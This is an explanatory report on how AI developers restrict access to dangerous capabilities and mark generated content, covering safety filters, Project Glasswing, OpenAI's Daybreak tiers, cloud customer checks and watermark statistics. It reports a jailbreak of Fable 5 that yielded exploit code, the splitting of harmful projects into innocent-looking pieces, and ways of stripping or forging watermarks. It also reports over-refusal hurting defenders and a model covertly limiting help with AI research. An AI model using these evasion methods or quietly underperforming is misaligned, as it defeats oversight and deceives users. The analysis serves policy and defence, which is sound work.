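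A provider can also reduce the harm each false alarm does to honest users. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead, with a notice to the user. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to an honest user, 5,000 wrongly blocked requests do only as much harm as 1,000 outright refusals. This works as long as the weaker model can't help an attacker much. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the substitute as Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can block a request because of text the user didn't write.

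Forrester quotes Anthropic as saying that the switch to a weaker model occurs in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Biologists were affected far more. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote its rules for what the filter should block, took advice from experts, and retrained the filter on examples based on the new rules. In its tests, the change cut biology-related switches by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most, while questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model.

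Neither figure is an error rate, because a session can contain many requests and some requests were rightly blocked. The 85% figure mainly shows how crude the first filter was.

Filters also use computing power, since each is a smaller AI system that runs on every request, and a second model must produce the substitute answer. Users pay part of the expense. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. These include biology requests, with Anthropic reasoning that wrong blocks are rarer there than in cybersecurity. A biologist whose request is wrongly blocked therefore pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

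### Project Glasswing and the first leak

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, was a much narrower form of access. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to roughly 50 organisations, among them Microsoft, Apple and Google, to let them repair their own software first. (Early press reports put the number at about 40.)

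The partners found many software flaws. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 in its Firefox browser, and Anthropic found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. By late May, the total had passed 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

That total includes suspected flaws as well as proven ones. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 6,202 of them were in over 1,000 open-source projects, and that reviewers had so far confirmed 1,726 as real. The others weren't necessarily false, since checking takes time. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the repair is installed, and Anthropic said the slow part of security work was no longer finding flaws but verifying them, telling the people responsible and getting repairs installed.

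On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, which is a sensible reason to give them access to the model before others. But it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It said general release would require much stronger safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. It expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

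The thousands of flaws are good evidence that defenders used their head start, but they don't show whether the restriction kept other people out. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to work out where to find the model. They reportedly still had access about two weeks later and had used the model regularly, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

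David Lindner, head of information security at the firm Contrast Security, called such a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also guessed that China probably had the model already. His point about the number of people with access is stronger. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. With hundreds of thousands of organisations, leaks are almost certain, and the provider has to rely on detecting them.

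The incident shows that a list of trusted companies is a poor guide to who can actually use a model. It doesn't show that restricting Mythos was pointless, because a few curious people with access are less dangerous than everybody having it, and nobody has linked this group to any damage.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI preferred to widen access by verifying more users. In April 2026 it planned to extend its more permissive security tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still began with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

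The programme, now called Daybreak, gained two special tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as studying malware or checking that a fix works. It provides the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters, which sometimes block legitimate work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for tasks such as developing attack code to prove that a flaw is serious. Everyone else has standard access.

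OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each version carries out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining more rights on a machine than an account should have. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber.

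The test measures how often a model complies with requests, not whether the resulting code worked, how many malicious users the safeguards stopped, or how often models refuse ordinary defensive work. Blue may be more useful than its 2.0% result suggests, since OpenAI designed it for less extreme requests.

Removing the filters in Blue made almost no difference on these requests (1.5% versus 2.0%), because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself learned to refuse them. OpenAI had to train another model to get from 2% to 95%.

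The model in the stricter tier, Red, is more skilful than the ordinary model at some tasks but not others. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which everyone can use, at turning known flaws into working attacks on one test. But Sol did best on a harder test involving the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, at least within the standard number of steps, and it also wrote better reports on flaws. Much of the dangerous ability is therefore already in Sol, behind its refusals. Someone who can get past its refusals gains a good part of what Red offers without applying for access.

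By late November 2026, the tier a user needed also depended on how new the model was. OpenAI listed the combinations in its help pages:

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
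| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue user therefore gets nothing extra on the newest general models. This is a cautious way to introduce a capability, but a verified defender without Red approval must either use older tools or face the same refusals as everyone else.

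Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18. They can't apply for Red, which is open only to approved businesses and enterprises, although a few individuals have it as an exception. An organisation has to describe its security work, and paying more doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects, so a company can give them to its security team but not its sales staff.

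Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for their own customers. Without this rule, one approved company could give thousands of unapproved ones access. A separate partner programme covers services for outsiders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the firms that can use the models in their security products.

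Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login, so a stolen password alone is not enough to take over an account. OpenAI also checks identities, monitors use and requires customers to attest that their work is legal. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts connections only from network addresses the customer has registered. Approved customers are not exempt from prompt storage.

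These measures are a serious attempt to ensure that only the people who applied for the tools can use them. OpenAI hasn't published how many applicants it turned away, how many approved accounts it later closed, or what those accounts had done. Without this information, outsiders can judge how the controls work but not how many people they stopped from misusing the tools.

### A biology scheme built around institutions

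Biology is the other field in which developers restrict access most. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, puts help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the three main dangers that strong safeguards should address. OpenAI offers professional scientists GPT-Rosalind, a model for work such as drug discovery and genomics. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026.

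OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access, Research and Discovery, each with its own models and biological safeguards. When an institution applies, OpenAI considers whether it does legitimate and beneficial research, and this review determines which tier it gets. Academic laboratories at US universities can apply under a separate plan, which doesn't let them connect the model to their own programs. Organisations that need only OpenAI's general models can request a less specialised kind of trusted access by describing themselves and their intended uses.

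Relying on institutions to vouch for users probably makes more sense in biology than in security. Someone developing a vaccine nearly always needs a laboratory, which has a safety officer and an address, while a good security researcher may work alone. But an institution can only vouch for its members up to a point, as the Mythos contractor showed, and a scientist with bad intentions will look exactly like any other colleague.

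### Fraudulent accounts and divided projects

Clifford warns in an overview of preventive techniques that none are wholly reliable. Access limits can fail when a person with some legitimate access lets others in, as in the Mythos leak. They can also fail through account fraud, where an attacker applies under a stolen identity, sets up a company that exists only on paper, or takes over the account of someone who has already passed the check. Security keys help against stolen passwords but not against false applications. Reviewing an applicant's employer and purpose makes a false application more work, but a patient state agency can supply both.

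Accounts also matter less if the attacker can avoid needing special permission by dividing a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent. Suppose each piece has the same 0.5% chance of triggering the filter as an honest request. With 20 pieces, he has a 90% chance of getting all of them through, compared with 10% for a single openly harmful request. If one piece triggers an alarm, that alarm looks just like the 5,000 false ones.

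Anthropic acknowledges this problem in biology, where sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks resemble ordinary research. For example, scientists producing a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against. A stricter filter would catch more pieces of a dangerous task, but it would also block more vaccine researchers. Looking at many requests together works better, as with the fraudster's 300 messages. Access checks help with this because it's easier to connect 20 requests from one verified person than from 20 anonymous accounts.

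Jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, also make identity irrelevant, because one that works for anybody gives everybody top-tier access. They vary a lot in importance, and Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades them by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

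### Who pays for the restrictions

Refusals heavily affect the people the restrictions are supposed to help. Axios reported in August 2026 that many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. An attacker who is refused can switch to a less restricted model or return to his old methods, while a bank's security team may be allowed to use only one or two products. Restrictions make the bank less safe if they slow its security team more than they slow the attacker.

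Small firms have a further disadvantage because Glasswing gives priority to organisations whose failure would affect millions, and a local clinic with its own booking software isn't one of them. Lindner thinks small companies may be least able to keep up with attacks that use AI, and he says defenders who don't use AI have no chance of keeping up.

The reply is that small firms can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. When Mozilla uses it to repair Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Security companies can pass on some of the benefit through their products, and Anthropic sells a code scanner built on its public models. This argument is good for software that many people share, but much weaker for the clinic's booking system, which nobody else will check.

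Limits on access hinder researchers in several ways. In August, for example, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models for professional work, and it had just enrolled the first participants in an access scheme for life scientists that it was developing with the US government. It has since introduced a verification programme that gives such professionals more permissive safeguards, so this particular problem may be shrinking.

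Independent testers have trouble too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how filters interfere with tests of Fable 5, lowering its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The lower score fairly reflects what the public gets when asking such questions, but it understates what the model can do. Anyone estimating the model's danger needs the higher score, and getting it requires the developer's cooperation.

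Hidden restrictions are worse than visible ones, because a researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may blame his own idea and abandon it, instead of using another model as he could after a refusal. Fable 5 originally limited help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic apologised and made these limits visible after AI researchers complained (Fortune, 2026).

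### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

Many of these complaints stem from a worry about power. If the best security tools are available only by permission, a private company decides which firms can defend themselves well. That company may also sell other products to the applicants, or compete with them. OpenAI objected in April to picking winners and losers, but by November it too reserved its most permissive models for approved organisations. If access is limited, somebody has to choose who gets it, so the main question is who should choose and by what rules.

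In 2026, the US government helped decide who could use some models. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners. Both restrictions had eased by the time Fortune (2026) described them in July, with Fable 5 available to the public again and OpenAI about to release GPT-5.6. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, at first only to a group of US organisations after government approval on 26 June.

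According to DIGIT, the order was issued because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that other models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaw. If so, the jailbreak would score low on Anthropic's scale, and withdrawing the model worldwide was out of proportion to that one flaw. But Anthropic was not a neutral judge, and the same technique might later reveal more serious flaws. Officials may also have known of threats they couldn't disclose, and in Shavell's analysis such knowledge gives a regulator a reason to be stricter.

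Microsoft president Brad Smith accepted that the government was right to act on a real security concern about Fable 5, but objected to the lack of known criteria. In The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026), he calls the situation "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and adds that businesses can't plan without rules. A hospital that had built its defences around a model would have lost it overnight, with no way of knowing what would restore access.

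Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, decide who may use a model, instead of companies or the ministers in office. The body would sort models into three tiers by published criteria. Anyone could use modest models for learning, even anonymously. Users of more capable models for research and business would have to register, and then also pass identity checks as the models' abilities grew. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and every use would be recorded.

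The independent body that Toh and Jain propose would assess a model's capabilities, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field of use is, and its purpose and safety record. The model would be placed in the highest tier that any of these four criteria indicates, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it a school tutor. Toh and Jain recognise that developers can classify their own models quickly but without independent verification, while legal thresholds are slow and coarse. The body is meant to avoid both problems, but it would still need staff who understand the newest models and don't expect to work for the developers soon.

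Published access criteria seem worth having, whoever applies them. Rejected applicants could use them to challenge decisions, and it would be easier to see whether a company favours its own customers. Publishing the criteria wouldn't settle how strict the tiers should be, because a clear rule can still be too crude.

### Checking customers who rent computers

The checks described so far apply to people who ask a developer for special permission. Someone who runs an open-weight model doesn't need that permission but may still need to rent powerful computers, which gives the cloud company a chance to check them.

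Microsoft, itself a large cloud company, has supported such checks since at least May 2023, when it proposed know-your-customer rules for developers of advanced AI, similar to those banks follow to prevent money laundering (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) renewed and extended the idea on 8 December 2026, and Smith asked Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. He presented the checks as an additional protection for open-weight models, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). The checks would also make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power that US export controls prevent them from buying.

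The proposed checks are risk-based, so a student renting one machine for an afternoon wouldn't face the same questions as a company renting ten thousand. They would apply to two groups: customers who obtain computing power on the scale of the leading developers, and customers who get special access to high-risk capabilities. The provider would have to establish three things:

- who the customer is,
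- who ultimately controls the access, since the customer may be an intermediary or a company set up to hide its owner,
- whether later activity points to a stolen account, an attempt to evade the rules or serious misuse.

Because of the last of these, the check continues after the customer signs up, much as a bank verifies a new client and then watches for strange transfers. Microsoft's version would not have detected the Mythos group's curiosity or a well-prepared false identity at sign-up, but continued monitoring might have revealed that the wrong people were using the model.

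Microsoft also wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verification, monitoring and record-keeping. Otherwise a customer whom an American provider rejects can rent the same machines somewhere with weaker checks. Sharing information between providers would also make this harder, but one provider's mistake could then lead others to reject an innocent customer.

Microsoft might benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, compares the plan to pulling up the ladder. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft replies that the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies or open-weight models below the frontier, and that large providers should share their checking tools with small ones. That would lower small providers' costs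 but not remove them, because someone still has to examine the difficult cases.

The exemption also limits what the checks can prevent. A group that needs thousands of processors to train or run a very capable model would have to pass them or find a provider that doesn't require them. But the checks would not apply to a fraudster who writes his messages with a small open-weight model on a laptop, because he would never become a customer.

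## What does marking generated content achieve?

Marks in generated content help only after misuse, when someone wants to know whether a model made a text, picture or recording. They work well when the source, such as an advertising agency, has no reason to hide how the content was made, but much less well against people who mean to deceive, because they can alter the content or use a generator that adds no marks.

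Providers have four main techniques for identifying generated content. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and watermarks in images, audio and video are faint changes to the pixels or the sound. Provenance metadata is a signed record of a file's origin that is attached to the file. In output matching, the provider compares a suspicious item with stored outputs from its model.

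| Technique | What a match shows | Who can check | How the match is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | One provider's model probably chose many of the words | Holders of the secret key, or people with access to the provider's detector | Heavy rewriting; short passages |
| Image, audio or video watermark | One provider's system probably made or altered the content | Usually the same people | Heavy alteration |
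| Signed metadata | The owner of a signing key made a statement about the file, and nobody has changed the file since | Anyone with suitable software | Re-saving, format conversion, screenshots |
| Output matching | The model has produced the same or very similar content before | The provider | Paraphrase; missing records |

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watermark text by changing these probabilities. Before each token, a program uses a secret rule and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into green and red parts, often of equal size. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, which makes them more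 likely to be drawn. Readers are unlikely to notice, because the split changes with every step, but anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the splits and count the green tokens to detect the watermark.

In the main experiment, the program multiplied the odds of green tokens by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the model then picks "grey" 88% of the time. But if "Mathematica" has a 99.9% chance of following "Principia", the model still writes "Mathematica" more than 99% of the time, even when that word is red. The watermark is therefore concentrated where several words are plausible, and there is little of it in computer code, quotations or statements of fact.

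A human author who doesn't know the rule will hit green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the expected number of green tokens.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, and γ is 0.5. An unmarked text of that length would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30/7.07 = 4.24. Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 scores that high. If a university used this score as its threshold and checked 500 human-written essays, it would have roughly a 1 in 180 chance of falsely accusing anyone. A platform that checked ten million human-written texts a day would raise about 110 false alarms daily.

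Suppose someone rewrites half of the text. The 100 remaining original tokens still contain about 65 green ones, and the 100 new tokens contain about 50. The total is 115, which lowers z to about 2.1. One in 60 unmarked texts scores that high, so the result is no longer strong evidence that the text was marked.

This assumes that he rewrites one continuous half. Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because the colour of each token depends on the token before it, so a surviving token is only useful if the one before it survives too. If every token has an even chance of being replaced, z falls to about 1.1. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant with a single fixed green list, which avoids this weakness. But a fixed list is easier to discover, since the same words are slightly too common in every text.

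The text in the example is only weakly marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens each with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and found an average of 159.5 green tokens per text, which gives a z of 8.4. Rewriting a continuous half of such a text would leave z at 4.2, just above their threshold of 4. With ordinary random sampling, the test at that threshold detected 98.4% of the marked texts, including all 375 in which the model had the most freedom of choice. In the texts it missed, the model had typically repeated human writing from memory. None of the texts had been edited, so 98.4% is close to the best case.

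The false-alarm rate also depends on assumptions that real texts can break. If a phrase happens to be green and the author repeats it ten times, the detector counts the same coincidence ten times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the z-score still gives more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. A provider should therefore measure the rate on a large sample of human writing before anyone uses a match to punish a student or employee.

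Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities and picks one through a kind of tournament, in which a secret key and the preceding words determine the winner. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the words are still random, but the randomness comes from a different source. The model favours "grey" over "overcast" in some contexts but not in general, and the detector checks whether the word choices across a passage fit the key.

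### What a match on a text proves

A watermark match means that Claude was probably involved, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark even if a human wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude just to clean up or translate a release could end up with an AI mark on it. This is a real problem for translations but probably a small one for proofreading, because Claude chooses almost none of the words when it only corrects a few commas.

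Finding no match proves very little. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, from Anthropic, says this may happen because a passage is short, has been heavily edited or was generated before the model had marking. For several older models, the watermark can also become unreliable when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. And a text without Claude's key may come from another company's model, whose output Claude's detector can't recognise.

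In early December 2026, only selected organisations could use the Claude detector, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some businesses that have to check their own output. Keeping a detector private makes sense because if everyone could use it, a deceiver could keep editing a text until the match disappeared. But it also means that a customer who receives a suspicious email from his bank can't check it himself.

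A private detector also makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that a provider marks its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to confirm this for Claude without the key. Ten versions of a published test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model has one. A redesigned test asked the model to write a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. With this kind of watermark, changing only the last digit should change which fruit the model prefers.

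The probability of the favoured fruit varied by 0.57 between digits in Fable, but only by 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time. The planned verdict was still "inconclusive", because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others. An open model without a watermark also varied by 0.59 in a similar test. The best evidence came after Anthropic marked the two other models, when one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but a regulator checking compliance would do better to demand access to the detector than to repeat this exercise for every provider.

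### Pictures, sound and signed files

Images have far more room for a watermark than texts do. In a simple scheme for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, a program raises the brightness of a secret half of the pixels by 1 and lowers that of the others by 1. Nobody can see the change. The detector subtracts the total brightness of the second half from that of the first. In an unmarked picture, the two totals nearly cancel out.

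If brightness varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 50, the marked picture has a z of 1 × √1,000,000 / 50 = 20. Cropping it to a quarter of its area reduces z to 10. If compression then halves the strength of the mark, z is still 5, and only about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million would score as high.

The simple scheme works only if the detector can match each part of the picture to the right part of the original, so resizing or rotating the picture can defeat it. Modern systems use one neural network trained to add the mark and another trained to find it after such changes. The same principle applies to sound and video. Half a minute of CD-quality sound has over a million samples per channel, and a video has many frames to mark.

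Provenance metadata, by contrast, leaves the picture itself unchanged. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The tool that makes a file computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The tool writes a statement, such as "made with Claude", and signs the statement and the hash with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public certificate.

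A valid signature is strong evidence of who issued a statement and that the file has not changed since it was signed. Readers still have to judge whether the statement is true by how trustworthy the signer is. Cameras can sign photographs in the same way, so a news agency can show that a picture came from a camera, although the scene may have been staged.

Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and many format conversions drop it too. People routinely do both without meaning to hide anything. A watermark inside the picture is more likely to survive, but signed metadata can hold more information and gives almost no false alarms, so it makes sense to use both.

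### Comparing a text with what the model has written

A provider can also keep the outputs and search them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest this as an alternative to watermarks, and note that it raises privacy concerns, takes a lot of computing power and sometimes produces false positives.

An exact search fails as soon as anyone changes a word, so a practical system looks for shared pieces. It might store every run of eight consecutive words. A 200-word email has 193 such runs, and if the fraudster changes one word in the middle, 185 still match. A thorough paraphrase leaves almost none. The system also has to ignore common phrases, which would otherwise produce matches with many unrelated emails. A match does not always mean that the model wrote the text. If a user asks it to repeat a paragraph from a newspaper, the newspaper's own article will match the stored output.

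Matching text against stored outputs has a large advantage over an ordinary watermark because it can identify the account that generated the text, provided the account and time are stored with each output. It also works on code and facts, which allow few alternative wordings in which to embed a watermark. But only the provider can run the search, and it can't find outputs it has agreed with customers not to keep. Storing scrambled codes instead of readable text reduces the privacy risk somewhat, although anyone with the database could still test whether it contains a given sentence.

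### Watermarks that identify the user

The watermarks described so far are the same for all users, and Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key reveals the user, the organisation or the chat. A provider could instead give each user a separate key. An investigator would then test a suspicious text against every key, and a match would point to an account even if the provider had kept no outputs.

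Testing a text against every user's key makes false matches more likely. With a million users and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 90,000 per key, a text that none of them generated will match about 11 keys. To bring the expected number of false matches down to 0.01, the rate for each key has to be 1 in 100 million, which requires a z-score of about 5.6. A 200-token text would then need 140 green tokens instead of 130. If the share of green tokens stays at 65%, the text has to be about 350 tokens long, which is longer than many scam messages.

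User-specific marks are much better for checking suspects than for finding them. If other evidence has narrowed the search to five accounts, the chance of a false match at the original threshold is about 1 in 18,000. Even a correct match identifies only an account, and investigators need more evidence to identify the person who used it.

Watermarks that identify the user considerably reduce privacy. They could expose a whistleblower who polished a statement with a chatbot, or a dissident whose government can demand the keys. For most uses, it seems better to give all users the same watermark and keep records that a court can open, because a judge then has to approve each search.

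### Forged marks

An attacker can remove a mark to hide where content came from, or forge one to discredit something genuine. Researchers have shown that an attacker can learn to imitate some text watermarks by studying many outputs. Someone can also get a real mark onto human work by having the model process it. A politician could then point to the mark on a translated copy of a leaked memo and call the memo an AI fake. If marks identify individual users, a forger could make an innocent customer look guilty.

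Signed metadata is harder to forge as long as the signing key stays secret. If someone steals the key, they can sign false metadata that looks exactly like genuine metadata until the owner revokes the certificate.

### Which marking duties apply in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December for systems already on the market, so it now applies to both. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Content in circulation before August needs no mark,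 according to another firm, COBALT.

Article 50(4) separately requires those who use the systems to disclose deepfakes, as well as generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A scammer will ignore this duty. The duty on providers is more useful against misuse because it doesn't need the offender's cooperation.

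The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Images, audio and video generally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs none. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) puts the limit at 200 tokens. Providers must also offer a detector, in principle for free, though they may restrict a text detector to verified experts. They may also keep outputs so that content can be matched against them later, but the law firm PLMJ notes that this doesn't satisfy Article 50 on its own.

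Signing the code is voluntary, but marking is mandatory. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply, while others have to convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a readable marker in the content that identifies the right one. Otherwise a journalist would have to try each company's tool, which would also produce more false alarms. If 50 detectors each wrongly flagged one in 90,000 human texts, about one human text in 1,800 would be flagged by at least one of them.

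California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, applies from 2 August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The Act doesn't require marks in text. From January 2027 it also requires large platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users.

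China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, already involve the platforms. Providers must add visible labels to several kinds of generated content, including text, and put hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and warn viewers. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. This combines marking with logging, so the authorities can later find out who asked for an unlabelled copy.

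### Who applies the marks and who shows them

The European Commission lists 95 signatories of the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include the image generator Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These three may still have to comply with the law in Europe, and may already mark their content. But someone who wants to deceive people needs only one good generator that doesn't mark its output, or a downloadable model whose marking they can switch off.

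In late September 2026, Anthropic's list of models showed some older ones without a text watermark, but by early December every model on the list had one. The list also showed a text watermark for customers using the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, except for the old Claude Opus 3. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way of limiting it to Europe, so the EU rule also affects an email that an American fraudster generates with Claude and sends to an American victim.

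A mark helps the public only if somebody reads it and displays the result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks providers will have to work with platforms to make marks visible. He also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. If that is right, platforms that earn money from engagement have a reason to keep labels small, and voluntary display will probably work less well than hoped.

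Text watermarks may be most useful to platforms that investigate whole campaigns. A post of 30 tokens, 65% of them green, has a z-score of 1.6, which is too weak to be useful evidence on its own. But if a platform suspects that one group runs 100 accounts, it can test 100 different posts of this kind together, for a combined z-score of about 16. This works only if the model marks even its short answers, which the European code doesn't require.

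### What marking costs

The loudest complaint in August 2026 was that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Anthropic says its own tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites two comparisons by Google DeepMind. In one, Google gave some users of its Gemini chatbot a watermarked model and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the other, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code sets a minimum length.

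Desyatirikov cites research that did find drawbacks, including lower performance on practical tasks and less faithful following of instructions. The findings are compatible, since watermarks differ in method and strength. A strong preference for green words makes a model use words it would not otherwise have chosen, while SynthID-Text picks among words the model was already likely to use. Thumbs-up ratings would also miss a small loss of accuracy that users don't notice. SynthID-Text probably has a negligible effect on the quality of ordinary prose, but the ratings are weak evidence about its effect on exact work such as legal drafting.

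False trust in unmarked content is a more serious drawback. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 900 are photographs, 90 are harmless AI images and 10 are AI images meant to deceive. Marks remain on 80 of the harmless images but on only one of the deceptive ones, because deceivers try to avoid them. Of the 919 unmarked pictures, 9 (0.98%) are deceptive, compared with 1% of all pictures before marking. A viewer who assumes that an unmarked picture is safe has gained almost nothing and may now be less careful.

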